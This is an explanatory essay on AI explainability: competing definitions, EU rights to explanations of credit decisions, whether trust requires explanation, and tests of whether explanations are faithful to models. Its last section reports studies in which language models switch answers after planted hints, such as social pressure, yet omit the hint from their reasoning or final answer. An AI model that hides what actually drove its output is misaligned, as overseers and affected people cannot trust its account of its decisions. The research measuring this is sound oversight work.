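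Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and drew four conclusions about everyday explanations. They are contrastive, because people ask why one thing happened instead of an alternative, which Miller calls the foil. They are selected, because people expect one or two causes rather than the complete list. Causes satisfy people more than probabilities do. Explanations are also social, because the explainer adapts them to what the listener seems to believe.

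The right answer can depend on the foil. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door instead of leaving it closed, but not why she opened it instead of switching on the air conditioning. A foil can also make an explanation simpler. Miller imagines a program that labels pictures of insects and spiders. To explain why it labelled a picture "spider" rather than "beetle", the program only has to point out that the animal has eight legs instead of six, and can leave out the eyes, wings and sting.

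In the loan example, the Shapley values explain why the applicant's score was 0.80 rather than the typical customer's 0.30, but the applicant wants to know why it was not below the bank's limit of 0.60.

Software engineers have tried to write definitions precise enough to build from. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four definitions from requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that specifies what a system must do. The strictest, by Köhl and colleagues, defines an explanation as information that makes any representative of a target group understand a particular aspect of something in a given context. Chazette's version only requires the information to contribute to understanding. Leue and colleagues combine the versions and add a goal, such as earning a user's trust. They also require the information to be provably correct and its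 contribution to understanding to be measurable.

They also distinguish the system that explains from the system that needs explaining. In their example, Bob orders from a smart coffee machine, gets no coffee and gives up. An app on his phone later explains that the machine was still cleaning itself, though Bob might have preferred to know this earlier.

Formal standards have not ended the disagreement. Leue and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act and IEEE 7001-2021, an engineering standard on transparency, both recognise the need for explainability, but that developers still lack a definition they can put into practice. They also cite an analysis that found the AI Act too abstract to yield specific measures.

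| Definition | What it describes | For whom | Must it be true to the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | A system's abilities | A user who depends on the system | Not stated |
| Lipton's simulatability | A model | A person with limited time | Yes, because the person works through the model itself |
| Miller's interpretability | A degree of understanding | An observer | Yes, because the observer must understand the actual cause |
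| Köhl and colleagues | A piece of information | Any representative of a target group | Only if nobody can "understand" something false |
| Leue and colleagues | A piece of information | A representative of a target group | Yes, provably |

### Transparency, interpretability and justification

An organisation is usually called transparent if outsiders can see what it does. Lipton's definition of transparency is stricter because it also requires people to understand what they see.

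*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* adopts Anders Søgaard's distinction between two kinds of opacity. With training opacity, experts cannot say how the training data led to the model's weights. With inference opacity, they cannot say why the trained model gives a particular output for a given input. A hospital could publish its entire training set, and its doctors might still not know why the model flagged a particular scan.

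Authors use "interpretability" in at least four ways. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, applies it to models that people can understand directly, and objects to the growing literature that explains black boxes instead. Miller uses it for the observer's degree of understanding. Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026), in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, treat it as passive because the system discloses its workings and leaves the user to make sense of them, whereas an explanation is made for a particular audience. Zerilli (2022) uses it for a property of explanations rather than of systems.

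Separate definitions can reconcile these uses. Transparency is access to a system's workings. A model is interpretable if a person can read its logic directly. Explainability is the broadest of the three terms. It depends on the person and the purpose, and either an interpretable model or a post-hoc explanation can provide it.

A justification, as Miller puts it, explains why a decision is good, without necessarily describing how the system reached it. *Justifiability and AI* makes the same distinction using two terms from philosophy: a motivating reason is what moved someone to act, and a normative reason is what makes the act right. "The model gave you a high risk score because of your debts" is an explanation. "People with debts like yours often fail to repay, and the law allows us to consider that" is a justification. A bank can have either without the other. MYCIN, for example, could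 explain its advice but often could not justify it.

### Four hard cases

A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about an input until it reaches an answer. If a tree has 10,000 end points and is balanced, no path needs more than 14 questions, because 14 yes-or-no answers can distinguish 16,384 cases. If the tree decided applications, a clerk could check one refusal in a few minutes, but nobody could keep the whole tree in mind or say in general which applicants it refuses.

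Lipton distinguishes the size of a model from the work needed to compute one output, and concludes that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. By Miller's standard, even a single path through the tree is a poor explanation, because the applicant has to read up to 14 conditions to find the one that mattered. A better explanation would compare the applicant's path with the nearest path that ends in approval and report where the two differ.

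A company that publishes every weight of a language model has disclosed everything about the trained model, but the model still fails Lipton's tests of simulatability and decomposability. Publication does let outsiders apply methods that need access to a network's internals, such as LRP. Leue and colleagues allow one system to explain another, so a model that cannot explain itself could become explainable once someone else builds the right tool.

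Suppose an engineer gives the refused applicant a complete and correct record of the model's calculation. Miller calls this causal attribution, which is only the first part of explaining, and thinks it unreasonable to expect lay users to interpret such a chain of causes, however well it is presented. Under the requirements engineers' definitions, the same record can be an explanation for another engineer but not for the applicant.

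*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) models explanation as a search through networks of knowledge. In this model, explanation can fail even if the explainer knows everything, communicates perfectly and has no reason to mislead. Explaining may be harder for those who know more. This is a theoretical result, not an experiment on people, but it suggests that lay readers may never understand some correct explanations of very capable systems.

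**An explanation can be convincing but false.** A bank could satisfy a rejected applicant by blaming a late phone bill when its model actually relied on the applicant's postcode. Lipton warns that developers who tune explanations to please people may produce misleading ones, intentionally or not. People also give misleading explanations. Journalists and social scientists have shown that when colleges cite "leadership" or "originality" in admissions decisions, they are often disguising racial or gender discrimination. Miller points out that an explainer who mainly wants to win trust may do better with a convincing story than with the true cause.

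Leue and colleagues require explanations to be provably correct, which rules out the bank's story but also too many other explanations. They assume that engineers build a system from a formal model and can deduce explanations from that model. This may be realistic for a coffee machine, but not for a large trained network, where most explanations are approximations. Beyer and colleagues even say that all explanations are "wrong" in a sense, because they are useful only if they simplify.

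A more practical rule is to allow omissions but not falsehoods about the point in question. An explanation of the loan refusal may leave out the credit history, which had little effect, but it must not name an input that played no part. Moshkovitz and colleagues similarly consider faithfulness necessary in most cases but not sufficient, because a correct explanation can still be too coarse to give any insight.

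### How purpose and audience change the explanation

Lipton observes that people ask for interpretability when a model's accuracy score does not capture everything they care about, and they care about different things. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked survey respondents what their explanations were for and let them give several answers. Of the respondents, 58.8 per cent named understanding patterns in data, the same share named increasing trust, 52.9 per cent named debugging, and only 8.8 per cent named complying with regulations.

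A developer debugging a model wants to find its faults before anyone else does. Lipton describes a model that predicted patients' risk of dying from pneumonia and rated those with asthma as being at lower risk than others. They did die less often, but only because doctors treated them more aggressively. Using the model to decide whom to treat first would have endangered these patients. Testing its accuracy on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the fault, because those records would contain the same pattern. To find it, the developer needs to see what the model has learned about patients in general. The explanation can be long and technical, and can omit anything unrelated to the fault.

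Miller warns that the experts who understand a model best are not well placed to judge which explanations help lay users. Paderborn University likewise reports the criticism that current methods have been shaped more by developers' needs than by users' needs.

A doctor has to decide about one patient and may have information that the model lacks. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical AI is a problem insofar as it undermines efforts to make sure that the model works beyond its training data and to help doctors make good decisions with it. The people who validate the model can do much of the first task, but for the second, the doctor needs to know whether to follow the model's advice in the case at hand.

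One proposal is to build the explanation around the doctor's likely answer. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) argues that the foil should represent the decision-maker's reasoning, so that the explanation addresses the gap in it. A doctor who expects bronchitis would learn what points to pneumonia instead. A general list of the model's reasons might not mention the finding the doctor overlooked.

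A refused loan applicant usually wants to know whether the decision was wrong and what would change it. Lipton writes that an explanation can support a challenge only if it rests on claims that someone could prove false and there is a way to correct the decision if they do. An applicant can dispute "You owe £18,000" with a bank statement, but "Your profile did not meet our criteria" gives them no specific claim to disprove.

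The applicant's interests can conflict with the lender's. Lipton notes that people can improve their debt ratio, one of the inputs to American credit scores, by asking for a higher credit limit while spending as before. This raises their score without making them more able to repay. A lender therefore has a reason to keep its explanations vague, besides protecting trade secrets.

### What EU law gives a refused applicant

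The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions about them that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a guide by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes how a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA widened this rule. The credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a lender or other company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to do business with someone. Using a score calculated by another company therefore does not exempt a lender from the rule.

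That ruling left open how much the person may learn. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, so the refusal made little sense, and she complained to the Austrian data protection authority.

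The Court held that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision (CJEU press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the company must explain the procedure and principles behind the decision but does not have to disclose the algorithm. If trade secrets stand in the way, the matter goes to private proceedings.

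The ruling thus defines an explanation by its audience and purpose, much as the requirements engineers do. A company could not satisfy it with an accurate formula that the customer cannot understand, because the formula would not help the customer challenge the decision.

The AI Act adds a second right. In the version of Article 86 set out in *EU AI Act*, a person can require the organisation that used an AI system to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR rule, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it also covers decisions that a bank employee bases on a model's output.

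The date from which applicants can use this right is less clear. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act's timetable through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amended timetable, which appears in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, makes 2 August 2026 the general starting date and does not list Article 86 among the exceptions, so on that reading the right already applies.

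However, the new timetable postpones the main rules on high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that these rules now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that this includes systems that assess creditworthiness. The postponed rules include nearly all of Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. A bank could argue that its credit model is not legally high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 does not yet cover it. An applicant could reply that Annex III already lists credit assessment and that the legislators chose not to postpone Article 86. Until a court settles the point, an applicant refused by a machine has a safer claim under the GDPR.

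### Must AI be explainable to be trusted?

Many organisations treat explainability as a condition of trust. *Trust in AI* (2022) collects examples, including advice from Google that interpretability is crucial to trusting AI systems. The argument behind such statements has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People should leave important decisions to an AI system only if they have good grounds to trust it.
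2. They have good grounds to trust it only if they understand why it produces its outputs.
3. They can understand this only if the system is explainable.
4. Therefore, people should leave important decisions only to explainable systems.

Few people would reject the first premise, and the third is close to a definition. The dispute is about whether good grounds for trust require understanding.

Baron (2025) argues in *Trust, Explainability and AI* that a sound record of past performance can justify trust in a system that nobody can explain. Patients reason this way when they take a medicine that has worked in trials, even if its mechanism is unknown. Similarly, Lipton points out that if trust only means confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model deserves it without any explanation. *Trust in AI* goes further and argues that interpretability is neither necessary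 nor sufficient for trust, whereas interacting with the system as a black box is both.

Fan, another philosopher, replies that opaque systems are not appropriate objects of trust at all. The two sides may partly mean different things by "trust". If trust is more than reliance, it matters how and why someone acts, not only how often they are right. A lender that, out of prejudice, turns away only people who would have defaulted is reliable but does not deserve trust. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, reviews the exchange and finds Baron's case stronger than Fan allows.

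Baron's argument has a practical weakness, because a system's good record is evidence only about conditions like those in which it was recorded. The pneumonia model would have had an excellent record for asthma patients until hospitals acted on its predictions. A careful trial could also have exposed the fault, but it might have harmed those patients. Explanations are valuable here because they can warn of such faults early, which is a weaker role than the one they have in the second premise.

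In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) questions whether explanation should be the goal. Krishnan first objects that "interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can tell whether a technical feature makes an algorithm interpretable. Krishnan also argues that interpretability is usually a means to something else, such as justifying decisions or avoiding discrimination, and that people who treat it as the problem to be solved overlook other solutions. For example, an auditor can check whether a lender discriminates by race by comparing refusals and repayments across groups, without explaining individual decisions.

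The first objection is now somewhat weaker. The requirements engineers' definitions name an audience, a context and a goal, so researchers can at least test whether a particular explanation works for particular people. But the definitions still rely on the word "understand", which is hard to define.

Krishnan's second objection is stronger, but it works better for some aims than for others. An audit finds only the problems that the auditor thought to look for, and few auditors would have thought to check whether a pneumonia model predicted lower risk for patients with asthma. Audits also assess results across groups. A lender's overall figures may show no problem while one applicant's file contains someone else's debt, and that applicant needs to know that the debt affected the decision. Krishnan could answer that access to the file and a review by a human would solve this without explaining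 the model. That would often be enough, although a reviewer who does not know what affected the score may not know which entry to check.

For some aims, there may be no substitute for an explanation. *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* (Cheon, 2025) argues that making algorithms explicable serves the autonomy of the people who use them to make decisions and the warranted trust of the people those decisions affect. A doctor who follows a reliable black box may get good results, but has handed over part of the judgement. In the EU, an applicant like CK is entitled to understand the decision as well as to challenge it, so a fair outcome alone would not fulfil the company's duty.

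*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* puts trust before explanation, reversing the usual order. If some explanations are bound to fail, people will have to decide whether to trust capable systems when nobody can explain the output to them. They would then have to base any trust on testing.

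## Whether an explanation matches the model

If a bank gives a refused applicant a reason that its model never used, the applicant wastes effort disputing it. Checking whether an explanation matches the model is hard because nobody has a list of the model's true reasons to compare it with. Researchers have devised indirect tests, but an explanation can pass one and fail another.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

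An explanation can be plausible to people without being faithful to what the model does. This was the risk in DARPA's option of training a second network to write explanations. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe a possible worst case in which a judge reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation of why a program predicts that a defendant will reoffend, and believes it shows the program's reasoning.

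People cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who could would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also reject common substitutes, such as comparing explanations with reasons that people have marked as correct. This comparison favours explanations of what the model should have done, even when the model was wrong.

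Measuring whether users make better decisions does not establish whether an explanation matches the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would follow the model more often when the highlighting looked sensible, so their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would not show how the model reached its answers.

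Jacovi and Goldberg treat the description of a model as "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking. Language models compute attention weights, which control how much each word contributes to the processing of the others. Some researchers took these weights to be a built-in explanation, but later experiments cast doubt on this.

### Removing inputs and keeping them

If an explanation correctly names the inputs behind an output, removing them should change the output, and keeping only them should preserve it. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned these two expectations into scores for models that classify text. Let m(x) be the model's score for its original answer when it receives the full input x, and let r be the inputs that the explanation ranks highest. Then:

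- comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)
- sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model's score fell when the supposedly important inputs were removed. For sufficiency, a low number is good because it means those inputs alone almost restore the original score. When an explanation scores every word, DeYoung and colleagues repeat both tests with the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words and average the results.

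They ran the tests on seven collections of texts in which people had marked the passages that support the right answer, so they could compare faithfulness with plausibility. On MultiRC, a collection of reading-comprehension questions, attention weights agreed with people's markings better than LIME's scores did (0.244 against 0.208, where 1 would be perfect). But removing the words with the most attention lowered the model's score by only 0.036 on average, hardly more than the 0.029 for words chosen at random. Removing LIME's top words lowered it by 0.213. LIME beat attention on comprehensiveness in all seven collections and agreed better with people's markings in two of them, so a more faithful explanation can also be more plausible.

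DeYoung and colleagues regard some of their models as faithful by construction, because one network picks out a passage and a second network answers from that passage alone. One such model scored 0.914 out of 1 at classifying film reviews as positive or negative, but its passages scored only 0.124 for overlap with the ones people had marked. The design guarantees that the second network used only the chosen passage, but it does not show why the first network, which read the whole review, chose it.

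The loan example shows how the two tests can give different results. The applicant's score is 0.80, and removing an input means setting it to the typical customer's value. Suppose three explanations each rank a different input first.

| Input ranked first | Score without it | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Score with it alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
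| Debt | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| History | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Both tests put history last. Comprehensiveness ties income with debt, while sufficiency prefers income.

The difference comes from two joint effects of 0.10 each, one between high debt and low income and the other between high debt and short history. Removing an input eliminates its own effect and every joint effect it belongs to, which is 0.20 + 0.10 for income and 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.10 for debt. Keeping only one input preserves its own effect and no joint effects. The Shapley value falls in between because it counts half of each joint effect.

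If each input affected the model's output independently, the two tests would always rank explanations in the same order. Jacovi and Goldberg list this independence among the assumptions behind existing faithfulness tests, and note that other researchers have justifiably questioned it.

A third measure is the number of top-ranked inputs that have to be removed before the decision flips. It also cannot separate income from debt, because removing either one lowers the score to 0.50, below the bank's limit of 0.60. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that explanations that score best on this measure can score worst on sufficiency.

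*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) points out that researchers commonly treat the passages people mark as the gold standard, even though those passages, and explanations that resemble them, may score badly on sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

These tests remain popular because they take little compute and need no access to a model's internals. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 56 per cent of the papers they examined claim to test faithfulness in some way. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) used both scores on five language models and found that faithfulness often fell after pruning.

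### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) started from a weaker requirement, that an explanation of a trained model should depend on what the model has learned. They computed heatmaps for an image classifier, replaced the weights in its top layers with random numbers and recomputed the heatmaps. They then worked down through the network in 17 stages until nothing it had learned was left. At each stage they measured how similar the new heatmap was to the original, for example by checking whether the two ranked the pixels in the same order.

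The gradient, the simplest method they tested, measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed very slightly. It passed because its heatmaps changed as the weights did. GradCAM, which applies a similar calculation to one of the network's last layers, passed for the same reason. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as it works back through the network, failed because it produced almost the same picture after the randomisation as before. A combination of Guided Backpropagation and GradCAM also failed.

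Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. The outline of a bird stayed visible through several stages of randomisation, but the signs of the pixel scores lost their relation to the originals almost at once, which someone looking only at the overall picture could have missed. Adebayo and colleagues explain that the method in effect multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, so the photograph remains visible whatever the gradient is. They cite a proof that one version of LRP amounts to the same multiplication in some common networks, so the same caution applies to that version.

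In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of the false labels. These networks could only guess on new pictures, but the Guided Backpropagation heatmap for a handwritten 0 still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. The researchers also ran an edge detector, which uses no model, and its output looked strikingly like some of the heatmaps.

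A method that fails these tests is useless for finding faults in a model, because its heatmaps would look the same with or without the fault. Passing proves much less, because a method that generated a meaningless pattern of dots from the weights would also pass, as the dots would change with the weights.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questioned these failures, finding that the test's result depends on the task. If a picture contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, so their heatmaps will look alike. The paper therefore used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one model to name the digit and another to name the shape. A good method should highlight a different object for each model. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test.

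### Removing inputs and retraining

A network trained only on complete photographs may fail on a photograph full of grey holes because the holes are unfamiliar, even if they hide nothing important. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their image classifier was right on 76.68 per cent of ordinary test pictures, but only 0.5 per cent when they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with an average colour. A new network trained on pictures with the same kind of damage reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information needed for the task had therefore survived, and the first network's accuracy fell mainly because the damaged pictures were unlike those it was trained on.

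Their test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), works as follows:

1. Use an explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test picture.
2. Replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of pixels in each picture with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on each altered set of pictures.
4. Compare the fall in accuracy with the fall after removing random pixels.

A good ranking should cause a steeper fall than a random one. Across three large sets of photographs, the gradient, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients all did worse than random removal. Adding SmoothGrad, a popular technique that averages the results for noisy copies of each picture (15 in this test), did not help. Two variants did far better than random. One squares the scores before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, uses their variance. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain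 why, but they noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. A retrained network can often fill in scattered gaps from the neighbouring pixels.

This may be a weakness of the test as much as of the methods. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds a persistent bias in ROAR scores related to how blurry a heatmap is. A method could therefore get a better ROAR score by blurring its heatmap, without identifying more accurately what the network used.

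Retraining also means testing a different network from the one that needed explaining. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but their artificial example shows why retraining matters. They created data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the answer, and removed inputs using the worst possible ranking, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, the model's accuracy soon fell, which wrongly made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until they began removing the four informative inputs.

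However, the formula behind the data adds one shared random disturbance to all 16 inputs in different amounts. A model can use the 12 "uninformative" inputs to estimate that disturbance and subtract it from the other four. The original model therefore depended on the 12, and removing them damaged it. The retrained model recovered because it could cancel the disturbance using only the remaining four. ROAR correctly identified which inputs carry information about the outcome, but its result would mislead someone who wanted to know which inputs the original model used.

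### Why the tests conflict

The gradient passes Adebayo and colleagues' test but does worse than chance on ROAR, Hooker and colleagues' test. Guided Backpropagation fails Adebayo and colleagues' test, but squaring its scores or taking their variance gave the best ROAR results on one of the three photograph sets, the one of birds.

These results are consistent because the tests set different requirements. Weight randomisation checks whether an explanation depends on the model at all. Comprehensiveness checks whether the chosen inputs are necessary for the output, and sufficiency checks whether they are enough to produce it. ROAR checks whether other inputs could replace them. An explanation of the loan refusal that names only the debt can do well on weight randomisation and comprehensiveness but badly on sufficiency and ROAR, particularly if the bank's other records show who is in debt.

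The tests also disagree because every way of removing an input has side effects. Blanking out a word leaves an ungrammatical sentence. In a credit model that also used age, replacing a 19-year-old's one-year credit history with the typical ten years would describe a customer who could not exist. The model still gives a score for such a case, but that score may have little to do with how it treats real applicants. Retraining reduces this problem, but the model being explained is then a different one. Retraining also requires the training data, which applicants and most auditors don't have.

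*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) concludes that no single measure is enough for every task. Anyone reporting that an explanation is faithful should therefore state which test they used and how it removed inputs, so that readers can tell which requirement the explanation has met.

### When explanations disagree with each other

Practitioners meet the same difficulty when they run several methods on one decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same output, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all ignored differences in the scores, because LIME and Shapley scores are on different scales. They compared which inputs ranked highest, in what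 order, and whether each counted for or against the decision. One recalled two explanations of a loan refusal that disagreed on whether a past bankruptcy counted for or against the refusal.

Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k inputs that two explanations have in common. In the loan example, one explanation might rank the inputs as income, debt, history and another as debt, income, history. Their feature agreement is 0 for k = 1 and 1 for k = 2. Stricter measures also require the inputs to have the same rank, the same sign or both.

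The researchers then compared six attribution methods on four datasets. For a neural network that predicted defendants' risk of reoffending from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for several defendants. Feature agreement looked somewhat better because two top-five lists drawn from seven inputs must share at least three, so the measure cannot fall below 0.6. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10 per cent of the top 11 words.

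For photographs, how well the explanation methods agreed depended on whether they scored regions or single pixels. LIME and a Shapley method had a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement) when both scored whole regions. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. The participants chose the Shapley method in 66.7 per cent of the disagreements that involved it. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition, which is again a matter of plausibility. The study's best-known figure is that 86 per cent of respondents either used a personal rule of thumb or did not know how to resolve disagreements. That figure is based on only the 14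 participants who said they met the problem in their own work. Twelve of them gave such answers, and the other two proposed measuring faithfulness.

Krishna and colleagues suspect that explanations of complex models disagree because each is inaccurate in a different way. But some disagreements are harmless because the methods measure different things. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in an input such as income, while Shapley values divide the difference between a customer's prediction and a typical customer's among the inputs. Both can be correct even if they rank different inputs first. Users may mistake them for competing answers to the same question because their bar charts look alike.

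*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree, with a setting for how much agreement the developer wants. This would spare users some confusion and might make the model itself easier to explain. But two methods can agree and both be wrong, so the developer would still have to test their faithfulness.

### What attribution scores cannot show

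There is a mathematical limit on what one large family of explanation methods can do. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the reference cases. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties, which their supporters usually count as strengths.

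The theorem concerns what a person can infer from such a score about how the model behaves near a particular case. People often ask whether the output would rise or fall if one input increased a little, and whether the output depends on that input at all.

A simplified bank model shows the problem. It calculates a risk score by adding separate parts for income, debt and history, and the income part is 0.25 higher at the applicant's £24,000 than at the typical £39,000. The two properties together force income's attribution to be 0.25. In one version of the model, risk falls steadily as income rises. In another, risk rises until £26,000, then falls to the same level as in the first version at £39,000. The attribution is 0.25 in both, but earning an extra £1,000 a year would lower the applicant's risk score in the first version and raise it in the second.

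Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen for every attribution score and every pair of local behaviours, under two assumptions:

- Some of the reference cases lie outside the neighbourhood the person is asking about. Shapley values computed from training data nearly always meet this condition.
- The model could be any of a rich enough family of functions. Specifically, the family must allow any behaviour of interest near the case, joined to straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size qualify.

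Given these assumptions, they can always construct two models that behave in opposite ways near the case but receive the same score. To state the result precisely, let sensitivity be the rate at which a decision rule detects a behaviour that is present, and specificity the rate at which it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent, each in the worst case. For any rule that uses only the attribution score:

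specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves equality, with 0.5 for both. Without further knowledge of the model, the score is therefore not guaranteed to do better than guessing. This affects real uses, such as a study of clinical trials, quoted by Bilodeau and colleagues, that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on the results.

A worst-case theorem doesn't show how well attribution methods work on typical models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and compared what the attributions implied with what the networks did when an input changed. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, perhaps because those networks had learned simpler functions.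 On images, every method was close to random guessing.

The theorem does not show that Shapley values are miscalculated. They still divide up the difference from the reference cases, and a person who wants only that can use them. It also leaves several routes to the local questions:

- If the model is linear, all these methods recover its behaviour exactly.
- For a small enough change, the gradient gives the right answer.
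- A developer can restrict the model, for example by forcing risk never to rise with income. The model then no longer belongs to the rich family that the theorem needs.
- Anyone who can run the model can change the input and see what happens.

Bilodeau and colleagues favour the last route and calculate how many trials it needs. Suppose the output changes by at most L per unit of change in the input, and someone wants to detect a change of at least ε in the output within a distance δ. For one input, n random trials succeed with probability at least 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials give 92 per cent. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together, reaching about 20,000 for ten inputs. A bank can easily run the few trials needed for a question about one applicant's income. Counterfactual explanations use the same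 kind of search.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" has a different sense here, meaning that the ranking puts every pair of inputs in order. If salary and rent carry nearly the same information, one accurate model may rely on salary and another, after retraining, on rent. A ranking that orders the two inputs must then either change after retraining, which makes it unstable, or be wrong about one of the models, which makes it unfaithful. The remaining option is to leave the two inputs tied, which makes the ranking incomplete.

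Jacovi and Goldberg had expected negative results to accumulate, because a determined critic will always find a case where a simplified account of a model is wrong. They propose instead to measure how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and task, or for a particular range of inputs. An explanation could then be good enough for ordinary salaried applicants even if it failed for people with unusual incomes.

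### Chain of thought as the hard case

A chain of thought is ordinary prose, so it offers no ranked list of inputs to remove or keep. Researchers get round this by planting a cause themselves:

1. They ask a language model a question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that the user believes the answer is C.
3. They select the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
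4. They check whether the reasoning text mentions the hint.

Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess applications. The model approves one, but refuses it after someone adds the note "The branch manager expects a refusal". If the model's written reasoning then discusses only the applicant's debts, it omits the note that changed the decision. Across many such tests, the faithfulness rate is the share of changed decisions for which the reasoning acknowledges the added hint. Unlike the removal tests, this experiment uses natural-looking inputs, and the experimenters know one true cause of the change because they added it.

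*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's 2025 experiments of this kind, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often did not mention what had influenced them. The faithfulness rate was as low as 25 per cent for some types of hint.

*Lie to Me* (2026) extended the test to several developers' models, whose weights anyone can download. These models write "thinking" text before a separate answer for the user. Three of them acknowledged the hint almost only in the thinking text.

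| Model | Thinking text mentions the hint | Answer mentions the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

Someone who reads only the answer would therefore almost never learn about the hint, but a developer who can read the thinking text usually would. In every family of models, hints that applied social pressure were acknowledged less often than hints that involved breaking a rule.

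These percentages depend on who or what decides that a text "mentions" a hint. *Lie to Me* used two automatic judges. Overall faithfulness was 69.7 per cent when judged by a language model and 82.6 per cent when judged by a combination of keyword rules and a different model. For hints in which the user expresses an opinion, the two results differed by 43 percentage points. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), is mainly about this sensitivity. If two studies use different judges, a difference in their results may therefore be due more to the judges than to the models.

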